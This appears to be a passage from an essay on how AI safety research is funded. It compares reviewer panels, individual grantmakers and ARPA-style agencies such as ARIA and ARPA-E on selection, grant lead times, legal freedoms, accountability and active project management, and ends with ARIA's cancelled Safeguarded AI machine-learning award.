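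This reasoning assumes that the only loss from a failed project is the grant money. Some AI safety projects could do harm, for instance by publishing a reliable way to strip the safeguards from a model. For these projects, the lowest score deserves the most attention, and it is dangerous to let many people each decide alone whether to fund them. If 40 people with budgets consider a harmful proposal, and each independently has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them funds it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

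No formula can replace reading the comments. If the third reviewer gave B a 1 because she had tried the method and found that it measures something else, her opinion should outweigh the other two. If she simply dislikes research on models' internals, it should count for little.

### What reviewers' scores can predict

Review panels have some ability to predict which projects will be productive. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The relationship held after adjusting for applicants' publication records, past grants and institutions, so the scores reflected more than applicants' reputations.

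This result is also correlational, and it covers only funded proposals. Goldstein and Kearney report that Ferric Fang and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that scores predicted output among the top-ranked grants but not for the majority.

To test how far reviewers agree with each other, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). On average, two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no closer than their ratings of two different applications. But NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers were trying to separate strong proposals from other strong proposals, and they might well have agreed about a bad one.

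The two findings are compatible because a weak signal can show up clearly across 130,000 grants and still be useless for choosing between two good proposals near the funding line. A panel is therefore probably worth using to remove weak proposals and pick out a few exceptional ones. For the proposals in between, a funder is unlikely to lose much by letting someone choose on other grounds, because the panel's ranking holds so little information.

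Noise alone would hurt A and B equally. The more serious criticism of panels is that they are biased against new ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues had 142 medical researchers each score 15 proposals from a pool of 150, producing 2,130 evaluations. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

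Only the second of these results has a firm causal basis. Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers to proposals at random, so a reviewer's closeness to the topic was unrelated to the proposal's quality. They could not randomly assign novelty to existing proposals, so the very novel ones may also have been worse in ways the study could not measure, and may have partly deserved their low scores. The finding on expertise is directly relevant to B because its harshest reviewer may be the one who knows most about the method, which gives a programme manager a reason to ask that reviewer more questions before overruling her.

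### Did the overruled reviewers turn out to be right?

Goldstein and Kearney checked whether ARPA-E's low-scoring projects performed worse. They looked at publications, patent applications and signs of commercial progress, such as private investment or a new company. They ran 15 comparisons, using three definitions of a low score and five measures of output, and found no significant difference in 13. In the other two, projects with a very low minimum score were about 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of the outputs. One or two such results out of 15 could easily arise by chance.

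This is mildly reassuring about discretion, but the finding of "no significant difference" is imprecise. When projects are classified by average score, the data are compatible with low-scoring projects being anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to about 9 points more likely to produce a publication. The study also measured output within at most six years of a project's start, while ARPA-E hopes to change the energy system over decades. If the case for risky projects depends on rare large successes, average output over six years is a poor test of it.

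Programme directors had approved all 165 projects. Those that reviewers had also scored highly seem to have done little better than the rest, which suggests that the directors saw merits in the low-scoring proposals that the reviewers missed. A bigger gap in the comparison is that Goldstein and Kearney had no results for the high-scoring proposals that the directors turned down, which a panel would have funded instead. Their study therefore cannot show whether directors choose better than panels. The paper also discloses that Kearney invests for a firm that backs some companies with ARPA-E funding.

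### Tolerating failure and tolerating disagreement

People who argue for risky research often conflate tolerance for disagreement with tolerance for failure, but a funder can have either without the other. A funder tolerates disagreement when it selects a proposal that some experts reject. It tolerates failure when, after the award, it keeps supporting a researcher whose project has not worked.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute is known for tolerating failure. The best-known study of its approach, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), compared 73 Hughes investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. At the time, Hughes appointed scientists for five-year terms, let them change direction, and was lenient at the first renewal, while NIH grants usually tied scientists to a specific project for a shorter period. The study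 weighted the groups to make them similar and measured how each scientist's output changed over time.

Appointment as a Hughes investigator was associated with 39% more publications overall and 96% more among the most-cited 1%. Hughes investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than their least-cited work from before the appointment. An increase in both hits and failures is what we would expect if the investigators were taking larger risks.

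The study interprets the difference as an effect of the programme. It can support a stronger claim than the ARPA-E data allow because it followed the same scientists before and after Hughes chose them. The claim still assumes that the Hughes selectors did not spot something the weighting left out, such as a promising unpublished idea. Hughes investigators also received generous budgets and prestige, so the study cannot isolate the effect of tolerating failure. It provides no evidence about champions, because it concerns how the institute treats scientists after choosing them.

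ARPA-E has roughly the opposite mix. It accepts divisive proposals, then sets milestones and can stop projects that miss them. Tolerance of disagreement gets proposal B started, but if its first method fails in an interesting way, as the imaginary lie-detection team's did, the researchers can follow that up only if the funder also tolerates failure. A funder that wants the Hughes institute's results would need to copy its tolerance of failure rather than ARPA-E's selection.

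None of these studies concerns AI safety. The finding that reviewers' scores are noisy probably applies there too, since it doesn't seem specific to medicine. The value of backing divisive proposals is harder to transfer. ARPA-E's reviewers mostly agreed that better batteries would be useful and argued about whether a design would work. In AI safety, experts disagree about which dangers are real, so a split score may reflect that disagreement and reveal little about the project's chances of success. Citations and patents would also be poor measures of success for a test meant to prevent an accident.

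### Objections to discretion, and a troubled round

The oldest objection is favouritism. Someone who can override reviewers' scores could use that power to fund a friend, and rejected applicants have no ranking with which to contest the decision. ARPA-E guards against this with a rule on conflicts of interest, fixed terms and the director's approval. Goldstein and Kearney also found that reviewers' scores for a team's qualifications had almost no bearing on selection, which counts against the idea that directors simply backed well-regarded teams but cannot rule out favours to friends. Critics have also complained for decades about "old boy" networks in panel-based peer review.

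A more serious worry for AI safety is that people with discretion mostly fund people they have heard of. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, gives grants from $12m that it received from Open Philanthropy. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it considers only researchers nominated by established experts because it lacks the capacity to evaluate more. That is a fair reason, given how many people can apply. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, a small initiative it hosts, drew 581 applications for $1m. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 received money. But an unknown researcher with a strong proposal will find it hard to get a nomination.

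Having many funders helps less than it might, because the same people are involved in several of them. Oliver Habryka, who co-designed SFF's process, this year announced Lightcone Commons, a similar platform that expects to grant about $45m in its first round. He is one of its 15 evaluators, and Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz fund both SFF and Lightcone Commons. An outsider needs only one of 40 Speculators to say yes, but 40 people who read the same blogs and attend the same conferences offer many fewer than 40 independent opinions.

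SFF's 2026 main round illustrates a third problem, that someone may reverse the decision. The fund had expected to recommend $14m to $28m but recommended $63.13m across 115 grants. Most of the excess came from its freedom track, for which it had planned $2m to $4m and recommended $31.22m. Another $10.4m went through a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which appears to be an average of the human recommenders' views. If so, SFF has added some averaging to a process it built for champions.

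Before the results came out, Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that administers the process, admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and a "backlash from some Evaluators". Some applications that evaluators wanted to fund did not go forward. The company had consulted nine outside organisations, including FAR.AI, on 30 to 35 proposals whose balance of benefit and harm was in dispute. It had wrongly implied in earlier messages that this panel could veto grants, when the panel could only advise. Three days after publishing the recommendations, SFF withdrew one of them over the recipient's public statements. A Speculator's grant to the same person had already been sent.

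Supporters of discretion can reasonably reply that individual judgement did not cause most of this trouble. The recommenders followed the process, and the confusion arose when others reconsidered their choices. Some check on those choices is sensible, because a champion's rule works worst for proposals that might do harm. SFF's mistake was to leave applicants and evaluators unsure who could block a grant and on what grounds. ARPA-E largely avoids this problem because everyone involved knows before the call opens that the programme director recommends and the agency's director decides.

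## How long the money takes, and the legal freedoms that shorten it

A funder takes six steps to get from its first idea for a call to money that researchers can spend: it writes the call, accepts applications, reviews them, approves awards, negotiates agreements and pays. Lead time is the time from the opening of a call, or from an application, to the money reaching the recipient's account. It excludes writing the call, which is the slowest step for programme-manager agencies.

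### The six steps

ARIA's second group of programme directors arrived in April 2025. According to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), the agency had approved eight new programmes by March 2026. But the year had gone mostly into preparing theses and calls, and the seven opportunity spaces that the new directors had opened accounted for only £0.8m of the £128.5m ARIA spent on research that year. A grant programme with a standing call avoids this wait, because an applicant can apply as soon as she has an idea.

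Most ARIA programme calls have two application stages. Applicants first send a concept paper, which ARIA (2024) limits to three pages, and reviewers tell them whether a full proposal looks competitive. Under ARIA's *Applicant guidance*, discouraged applicants can still send a full proposal. The extra stage lengthens the process but can save applicants work. Suppose 200 teams want to apply, a concept paper takes two days and a full proposal takes 15. If every team writes a full proposal, they spend 3,000 days in total. If all 200 write concept papers and only the 50 most promising teams go on to write full proposals, the total falls to 1,150 days.

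The time a review takes depends mostly on how many people have to read the proposal and whether they have to meet. A regrantor can decide in an evening, while a panel has to find reviewers, wait for their scores and agree a date. Each person who has to approve the grant then adds a further wait. At ARIA, the chief executive signs off the projects that programme directors recommend, and the chief technology officer signs off opportunity seeds.

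ARIA checks identity, national security risks and conflicts of interest when a proposal arrives. If it selects the proposal, it carries out further checks, asks for a monthly breakdown of costs and negotiates a legal agreement before signing. A university gets a standard grant, while a company doing the same work gets a basic research grant if the work is at an early stage, or a research contract if it is closer to use. ARIA varies the form of agreement to comply with British subsidy law, which applies to it as it does to other public funders.

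Payment can be the hardest step for a small team. ARIA pays in arrears, usually every quarter, and asks for evidence for every item over £100. If a start-up spends £50,000 a month on an ARIA project, submits its first claim after three months and is paid a month later, it will have spent £200,000 of its own money before the first payment arrives. ARIA sometimes agrees to monthly payments, which would cut that sum to £100,000. A university can easily cover this, but a six-person evaluation company may need a loan.

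### Stated and measured times

Funders measure the time to an award between different start and end points, so their figures are hard to compare. NSF aims to decide within six months of the application deadline, and its grants office then usually takes about another month to make the award. Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, generally allows five months to tell applicants the result and three more to sign the grant agreement. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, sets a separate timetable for each call.

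DARPA set up its AI Exploration programme in 2018 to start projects of up to $1m within three months of announcing a topic. The table includes two small philanthropic funders, the GTR AI Safety Fund and BlueDot Impact. In September 2026, BlueDot took over Coefficient Giving's grants for people moving into the field. The dates for SFF and Lightcone Commons come from Manifund.

| Funder | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Kind of figure |
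|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | Application deadline | Funding decision | 6 months | Target |
| UKRI | Varies | Varies | Set call by call | – |
| Horizon Europe | Application deadline | Signed agreement | 8 months | Limit, with exceptions |
| DARPA, AI Exploration | Topic announced | Work starts | 3 months | Target |
| ARIA, opportunity seeds | Applicant hears the result | Signed agreement | 4 weeks | Target |
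| ARIA, AI Scientist call | Call opens (October 2025) | £1.5m of spending in the accounts (March 2026) | Under 6 months | Measured |
| Coefficient Giving, two calls | Application | Decision | Within 3 months | Target |
| SFF, main 2026 round | Applications close | Recommendations published | 161 days | Measured |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | Applications close | Recommendations | About 2 months | Target |
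| GTR AI Safety Fund | Application | First response | 21 days | Target |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Application | Decision | 5 days on average | Measured |

None of these figures covers the whole lead time. GTR's 21 days end with a first response, which may be a request for more information. ARIA allows four weeks for signing a seed agreement, but they begin only after the review, for which its general guidance gives applicants no target. Coefficient's three months apply to its calls for events and field-building, such as training programmes, and not to its call for technical research. A reasonable decision time also depends on the size of the award, since five days would be too short for $20m and six months too long for $5,000.

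The best evidence of speed at a programme-manager agency is ARIA's call for "AI scientists", systems that plan and run their own experiments. ARIA opened the call in October 2025, chose 12 nine-month projects, and had recorded £1.5m of spending on this work by the end of March. This was quick for a public body, but the call was for short exploratory projects and did not have to wait for a programme director to develop a thesis.

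Philanthropic funders are not always faster. SFF closed its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, so its applicants waited almost as long as NSF's target allows. Schmidt Sciences fell behind schedule with its 2026 decisions. Lightcone Commons expected to have recommendations around 23 October but had published no results by 1 November, although at least one applicant had announced a grant by then.

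SFF and Lightcone Commons both try to make up for slow rounds by letting individuals pay sooner. At Lightcone Commons, invited "direct grantors" can fund a project immediately, and the next round repays them out of the first money it allocates to that project. Oliver Habryka hopes to hold monthly rounds from early 2027 and to cut the average decision time to two or three weeks. A funder that pays early can't easily recover the money if it changes its mind, as SFF found when it withdrew a recommendation after a Speculator's grant had gone out.

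### What a delay costs

One way to put a size on the cost is to ask how far AI moves while a team waits. A common measure of progress is the length of the tasks a model can complete, in terms of how long they would take a skilled person. The AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), both estimate that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in t months:

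- 1.7 times in three months;
- 2.8 times in six months;
- 4.8 times in nine months.

Suppose the best model can complete tasks that take a person ten hours, and a team proposes a test whose hardest tasks take 40 hours. If the money arrives after three months, the best model can handle tasks of about 17 hours, and the test still has room to measure improvement. If the money arrives after nine months, the best model can handle tasks of about 48 hours and may pass nearly the whole test, so the team has to write harder tasks before starting.

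The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the doubling time were seven months, the model would reach only tasks of about 24 hours after a nine-month delay, and the test would still be usable. The trend also comes mostly from software and cybersecurity tasks, and skill at deceiving people or designing a pathogen may not grow at the same pace. But the calculation is good enough to show that nine months is a long time for a test of current models.

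Slow funding does the most harm to research on a single model. If a red team seeks a grant to try to break a new chatbot's safeguards, the developer may have replaced both the chatbot and the safeguards before the money arrives. Other researchers might still learn something from the team's findings, but it would be too late for the findings to help anyone decide whether to use that chatbot. Fixed sets of test questions also become outdated, but more slowly.

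Theory and test infrastructure stay useful for longer. A proof about when a hidden goal is detectable still holds after a developer releases a new model. A framework such as Inspect can run next year's questions on next year's models, and a sealed machine for testing secret models would be just as useful after a nine-month delay. This work can still become outdated, as the rewriting of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis showed.

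A funder should therefore worry less about its average lead time than about which work has to wait. Nine months of careful review is tolerable for a four-year theory project. To fund a test of one model, the funder needs either to decide in weeks or to have a team under agreement before the model comes out.

### What the Fast Grants organisers found

The best-known attempt to fund science quickly is Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen, the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started in April 2020 to support research on Covid-19. Scientists filled in a form designed to take less than half an hour, and the organisers aimed to decide within 48 hours and pay within days. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000. The organisers had raised more than $50m and made over 260 grants by the time they published *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021).

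The organisers surveyed the recipients, and 64% of those who replied said the work would not have happened without the grant. Another 32% said the grant sped up their work by a few months. When asked about normal funding, 57% of respondents said they spent over a quarter of their time on grant applications, and 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing money however they liked.

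These answers are weak evidence that speed caused more research. The recipients were grateful to the funder surveying them and might have hoped for more money from it. They also had to guess what would have happened without the grant, and people tend to underestimate how well they would have coped. Most importantly, the survey left out the scientists Fast Grants had rejected. If most of them found money elsewhere within a month, the 64% figure is far too high.

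A better study would compare how much was produced by applicants who narrowly won funding and those who narrowly missed it. Fast Grants would have suited this design because quick decisions near the cutoff are close to random.

The survey's answers about applications and freedom are more convincing, since scientists know how they spend their time. But these answers concern the burden and conditions of funding, and a funder could reduce both without deciding any faster. The pandemic also made 2020 unusual, because many scientists had dropped their normal work to study a new virus and the usual funders had no programme for it. AI safety is also a fast-moving subject, but it already has several sources of quick, small grants.

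ARIA's claims about speed have a similar weakness. Its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, writes in the annual report that a team building Arctic observation systems went from a concept to a battery ready for field use in three months, and that this could have taken up to four years by traditional routes. The four-year figure is an estimate, because the project was never run that way. The team also had help from a specialist engineering firm that ARIA funds, so faster payment was not the only reason for the team's speed.

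Fast Grants used private money and could pay almost anyone its organisers chose. A public agency that tried to copy it would face legal limits on how governments buy things and account for them. The United States and Britain have relaxed some of these limits for their programme-manager agencies.

### Other transactions in the United States

An other transaction is a US government agreement, separate from standard grants and procurement contracts, that is free of many of their rules. Congress gave NASA the power to make these agreements in 1958 and DARPA in 1989, and several other agencies now have it. The name comes from the NASA law, which let the agency enter into contracts, leases, cooperative agreements "or other transactions".

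A small red-teaming company new to government work needs an accounting system that satisfies federal auditors if it takes a standard contract that repays its costs. It also has to accept the usual patent clauses, which leave it owning its inventions but give the government a licence and, in some circumstances, the right to make the company license them to others. Many firms with commercial customers decide this isn't worth the trouble. Under an other transaction, the company can keep its normal accounts, negotiate narrower government rights over its attack software, and agree a fixed payment for each result.

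To pay for a prototype using this power, the Department of Defense generally has to involve a small business, a non-profit research institution or a firm that does little traditional defence work. Otherwise, the companies must normally cover at least a third of the cost, or a senior official must justify an exception. The agency can then buy the product without holding another competition if it chose the team by competition and the prototype works.

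When a funder and an applicant can negotiate every term, their lawyers may take longer to reach an agreement than they would to sign a standard form. Agencies probably save the most time once they have made many such agreements and can reuse their own wording. ARIA skipped that build-up by publishing standard agreements that applicants can read in advance.

The exemption also removes protections. A company that loses a bid for a standard federal contract can challenge the decision before the Government Accountability Office, which can recommend that the agency reconsider. For an other transaction, the office usually considers only whether the agency was entitled to use one. Taxpayers lose some of the auditing that would reveal an inflated price. This exchange is reasonable for a $1m experiment with a new supplier, but poor for a large purchase from an established contractor that can already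 handle the normal rules.

### What the ARIA Act allows

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 exempts ARIA from the normal public procurement rules, which tell most British public bodies how to advertise contracts and choose suppliers. It also exempts ARIA from freedom of information law, under which anyone can ask a public body for the documents it holds. Finally, the Act lets ARIA, in its decisions, "give particular weight to the potential for significant benefits" from research that carries a high risk of failure.

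ARIA uses open competition by default, but it can also choose a recipient directly. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) lists six new research awards of more than £25,000 from the first three months of the year, worth £29.1m in total. Four came from competitions. ARIA gave the other two, worth £2.0m and £3.5m (together about 19% of the total), directly to companies working on its *Scaling Compute* programme, which aims to make AI hardware cheaper. ARIA can also enlarge an existing award, and in March it raised a company's £1m research grant to £3.5m. A conventional public funder would often have to hold a new competition before making an increase of that size.

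The clause on failure helps ARIA defend an award that went wrong, so staff have less reason to protect themselves with extra reviews, though it doesn't speed up any particular award. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in September 2025 that having the clause in law had been extremely helpful, including with the National Audit Office, which audits public spending (*Oral evidence*, 2025).

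ARIA also does not need the government's permission for each programme, because the Treasury and DSIT approved a single business case for the whole agency. Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP and former minister, pressed the witnesses on what happens when ARIA draws down its money, because in his experience that is when officials start to intervene. Clifford replied that ARIA explains what the money is for but faces no separate approval. Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, described the process as a conversation between finance teams.

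This probably saves more time than the exemption from procurement law. A programme director would find it much harder to move £5m from a failing project to a promising one if a department had to approve the change. The arrangement also lets ARIA leave money unspent. In 2025–26 its limit was £183.9m and it spent £152.3m, about 17% less. Many public bodies rush to spend what is left before the financial year ends because they fear a smaller budget the next year.

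### What ARIA still has to answer for

ARIA reports to Parliament every year, and the National Audit Office audits its accounts. For 2025–26 the auditor found the accounts true and fair, confirmed that ARIA had spent the money for the purposes Parliament intended, and had no further observations. The audit is useful assurance against fraud and illegality, but it doesn't show whether *Safeguarded AI* was a good use of public money.

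Of ARIA's legal freedoms, the exemption from freedom of information law is the hardest to justify on grounds of speed. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, pointed out that DARPA is subject to such a law. Clifford replied that ARIA is small, needs to keep its administrative burden down and publishes a great deal anyway. He said an ARIA subject to the law but less open than today would be worse. That may be true, but an agency can publish its theses and also answer freedom of information requests, so Parliament doesn't have to choose between the two.

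Answering freedom of information requests would also cost ARIA little. It spent an average of about £145,000 per member of staff in 2025–26, so two people answering requests full time would add about £290,000 a year, or 0.2% of its spending. The better argument for the exemption is that requests might take up programme directors' time and make reviewers less frank, but the law already allows public bodies to withhold some commercial and research information.

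ARIA does publish more than many funders. After its programme on cooling the climate caused public alarm, it released the funded proposals and contracts. It also appointed an outside committee that cannot stop a project but can state its concerns in public without permission. But this openness is voluntary, so ARIA decides what to release. In its list of awards, for example, it names the two companies that received direct awards in March but doesn't say why it skipped a competition. A journalist who wants to know why cannot compel ARIA to hand over the documents. ARIA also doesn't give feedback to rejected applicants.

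ARIA's rules on conflicts of interest were also incomplete at the time of the hearing. Programme directors could not fund anything in which they had a financial interest, but ARIA was still developing a policy on directors who leave to join organisations they have funded. Gur said he planned to take it to the next board meeting. He did not expect the first directors to leave for at least 18 months, but ARIA had already committed roughly £450m, so there was already a risk of directors favouring future employers.

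Gur offered a different kind of accountability. He said that for any award ARIA had made, one of its 16 programme directors or its chief executive could explain why it was made and how it was going. This is an advantage over a large funder, where an award may reflect the average opinion of reviewers who never meet again. But it depends on the agency staying small and keeping its staff. ARIA grew from 53 staff to 86 in the year to March 2026. Its directors serve for three to five years, but it expects results to take a decade or more, so most of the people who could explain an award will have left by then.

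According to its accounts, ARIA spent £10.4m on staff and £13.3m on other operations in 2025–26. These running costs were 15.5% of all its spending. The other operations included £3.1m for offices, £2.9m for communications and events, and £2.3m for outside specialists who help programme directors manage awards. The year before, running costs were 46% of spending, because ARIA had hired its staff but had barely begun to pay for research.

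NSF spends roughly 5% of its budget on running itself. The comparison with ARIA makes NSF look leaner than it is, because NSF relies on thousands of outside reviewers whose universities pay for most of their time. It is also unfair to ARIA, whose research spending is still growing. If ARIA spent all of its planned £220m in 2026/27 and its running costs did not rise, their share would fall to 11%. But a programme-manager agency will always need more staff for each pound it awards, because its staff do work that a grant programme leaves to applicants and reviewers.

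ARIA was slow to start despite its legal freedoms. The government set it up in January 2023, and it spent only £16.5m on research in 2024–25, its second full year. Gur told the committee that this pace was expected, because ARIA had committed about £400m to programmes that would pay out over three to five years. Clifford said the biggest delay was waiting for a chief financial officer, and did not mention procurement rules or the Treasury. By law, ARIA could not come into existence until it had a chief financial officer, and the person it wanted had to work out a very long notice period in her old job.

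## How funders steer and stop projects after the award

Researchers who win a standard grant can mostly work without the funder intervening. NSF asks for a progress report once a year. Grant-holders can change their methods freely and need permission only for larger changes, such as a new aim or lead researcher. If they fall behind, they can usually get an extra year without extra funding. NSF rarely ends a grant because the research is going badly. It did cancel more than a thousand grants in 2025, but because they no longer matched the government's priorities.

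Programme-manager agencies do much more after the award, which they call active project management. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) lists it as one of three features that define ARPA-E, along with programme directors who have the authority to make decisions about projects and an agency director who maintains a culture in which they use that authority.

### Milestones, reports and options

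Active management starts from milestones. A weak milestone is an activity, such as writing a report on deception by month six, which a team can complete without learning anything. A better milestone is a test the project could fail. The imaginary lie detector, for example, might have to catch seven in ten lies by month six on a model the team has never seen.

Funders and teams can set milestones together. When ARIA opened the biggest competition in its *Safeguarded AI* programme in June 2025, it asked applicants to propose initial milestones, which programme staff would then refine with the winner. After that, the winner would send a brief report on progress and costs each quarter and meet the programme's other teams at a quarterly event.

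Applicants also had to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already performed, and to forecast their own results over two years while allowing for general progress in AI. This is sensible because an AI team can meet its milestones and still waste money. Suppose a team's software can prove 30% of a set of test programs correct, and the team promises 60% within a year. If it reaches 60% on time, but by then a general-purpose model that anyone can rent proves 65%, a manager who checked only the milestone would continue the project.

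DARPA often writes the decision to continue or stop a project into the agreement as an option. In CLARA, its programme on high-assurance AI, a project consists of a feasibility study (the base) and a proof of concept (the option), with combined funding capped at $2m (DARPA, 2026). DARPA commits only to the base. If the results are disappointing, it can let the agreement expire without exercising the option.

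A project funded with an option to extend ends unless someone makes the case for continuing it, whereas a multi-year grant continues unless an official acts to end it. That official may then have to justify the decision to an angry university. Officials find it easier to do nothing, so the default probably matters as much as the legal power to stop a project.

A manager can also extend a deadline, trim a budget, give a strong team more money or combine two teams. *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes such choices as "real options", a finance term for the right, but not the obligation, to make a business decision later. These options are valuable because the manager learns something about the project before deciding whether to use them.

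Reports take up researchers' time, and a team whose next payment depends on a milestone has a reason to promise something easy and keep quiet about problems. In safety research, a problem may be the most interesting result. The imaginary grant-holders made their discovery about role-playing models by investigating a failure that would have counted against them at a milestone. A good manager might have recognised the finding, but only if the team had told her about the failure.

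### When stopping a project pays

Suppose a funder starts ten projects, two of which would succeed if they ran to the end. Each project costs £2m in its first phase and £4m in its second. After the first phase, the funder can review the projects and stop some of them.

| Review after the first phase | Projects continued | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | £60m | 2 | £30m |
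| Stops 75% of failures and 10% of successes | 3.8 | £35.2m | 1.8 | £19.6m |
| Stops half of each at random | 5 | £40m | 1 | £40m |

The fractions are averages over many such portfolios. In the second row, two of the eight failures and 1.8 of the two successes pass the review. The funder gets slightly fewer successes from the ten projects but spends much less. If it uses the savings to start more projects on the same terms, it can start about 17 projects with £60m and get about three successes instead of two.

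Stopping projects at random is worse than not reviewing them at all, because the funder has already spent £20m on first phases and each success it stops leaves fewer successes to spread that cost over. A manager who chooses no better than chance therefore does more harm the more projects she stops, however quick and decisive she is.

To find how good her judgement has to be, let *s* be the share of successes that the review lets through and *f* the share of failures. The cost per success in millions of pounds is then

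(20 + 8*s* + 32*f*) / 2*s*

where 20 is the cost of the first phases, 8*s* the cost of continuing successes and 32*f* the cost of continuing failures. The review pays for itself if this comes to less than 30. A manager who mistakenly stops 10% of the successes needs to stop only about 16% of the failures to break even. If she stops half of the successes, she has to stop 81% of the failures. Wrongly stopping a success is so expensive here because successes are rare.

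The timing of the review matters too. If the first phase cost £4m and the second £2m, the same good review would reduce the cost per success only from £30m to £26.4m, because most of the money would be spent before the manager decided. This favours a cheap first phase and an early decision. But an early decision rests on less evidence, and a promising idea can look hopeless after six months. No formula gives the right timing, but a funder can at least ask what first-phase results would change its mind, because the review is a waste of time if none would.

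The example also assumes that a project either succeeds or fails at its original aim. A project that drops that aim and finds something else of value would count as a failure in the table, and a strict manager would stop it. The savings in the second row are therefore worth less in fields that depend more on unexpected findings.

### How ARPA-E's managers used their powers

The best evidence on real managers comes from ARPA-E, whose staff can abandon a project, raise or cut its budget, or extend or shorten its timetable. Goldstein and Kearney found in the agency's internal data that staff changed projects frequently, especially their timetables, and that poor performance was more likely than strong performance to prompt a change.

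This pattern suggests that ARPA-E's managers use their powers mainly to limit losses. A funder that depends on a few big successes might do better to give its strongest projects as much attention as its struggling ones, since another £2m for a team that has just beaten its target could be worth more than £2m saved on a team that has missed one. But successful projects are easy to leave alone because they have fewer problems to draw a manager's attention.

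Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects whose timetable or budget had been cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects of the same final size. Suppose ARPA-E cuts one project from $3m to $2m and plans another at $2m from the start. If the two were equally promising, we might expect similar results from the same money. The cut projects did worse, which fits the idea that managers had spotted the weaker ones.

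The cut itself may also have caused some of the poor output. A team that loses a third of its budget halfway through may have to dismiss a researcher or abandon a half-built experiment, while a team that planned for $2m has neither problem. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management, combined with a willingness to take risks at the start, can make mission-oriented research funding more productive. That is plausible, but the data can't separate the effect of good judgement from the damage done by the cut.

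The hardest number to find is the share of would-be successes that managers stop by mistake, because a funder never sees how a stopped project would have turned out. It was 10% in the example, and the argument for reviewing depends on it being low. A funder could estimate it by having managers mark the projects they want to stop, then continuing a few of those at random. This would cost little for a portfolio of small first phases, but a public agency might struggle to explain to auditors why it had paid for projects its own experts wanted to end.

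There is little research on ARPA-style agencies in general. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, an official who had worked at such agencies for 11 years before helping to set up ARPA-H recalls his surprise at how little anyone knew about what makes them work.

### The first plan for *Safeguarded AI*

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is an unusually well-documented case of a funder changing course in AI safety. David Dalrymple's original thesis, from early 2024, proposed a way to benefit from AI systems that were too dangerous to release. A very capable AI system would stay sealed in a secure facility. For example, human experts, helped by weaker AI, would write a mathematical model of a power grid and the conditions that keep the grid safe. The sealed system would then design a controller for the grid and prove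 that it meets those conditions. Only the controller and its proof would leave the facility. ARIA called the system of checks a "gatekeeper", and hoped that a profitable demonstration would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only through a gatekeeper.

Two of the £59m programme's three parts were tooling and applications. Tooling covered the mathematical language and the software for writing and checking proofs, and ARIA (2024) opened the programme with a £3.5m call for this work. Applications would test the system in fields such as energy, telecommunications and health. ARIA set aside £5.4m for a first phase, in which teams would find out what users needed, collect data and design tests. It expected two to four groups to then go on to "significant funding".

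The third part was machine learning, for which ARIA planned a single award of £18m, nearly a third of the whole budget. The winner would adapt existing frontier models (the most capable available) to write the mathematical models, reason about them, find the proofs and train the controllers. Criminals could misuse these abilities, so ARIA wanted the winner to have first-class security and a board whose sole mission was to serve humanity. It barred companies and universities from hosting the work directly, though either could create a separate non-profit for it. ARIA said Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, would support the effort as the programme's scientific director.

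ARIA split this award into phases. In April 2025, it offered a total of £1m to up to five teams, so that one or two people in each could spend three and a half months planning the new organisation. It warned them that it might choose "to fund zero teams" in the end. On 25 June, it opened the £18m competition to everyone, including teams without first-phase money, with a deadline of 1 October.

The parts of the programme depended closely on one another. The machine-learning organisation was to approve the requirements for some of the tooling software in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the finished code in late summer 2027. The applications teams would use the results of both the machine-learning and the tooling work.

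### The cancelled award and the new thesis

ARIA never made the £18m award. Dalrymple explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025. He said every new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, showed the same trend. He now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities that ARIA was about to pay for.

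Close to the deadline, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that they would more likely than not reject every applicant. The chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" It had not occurred to Dalrymple that they could. He quickly agreed, and so did Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, when they called him.

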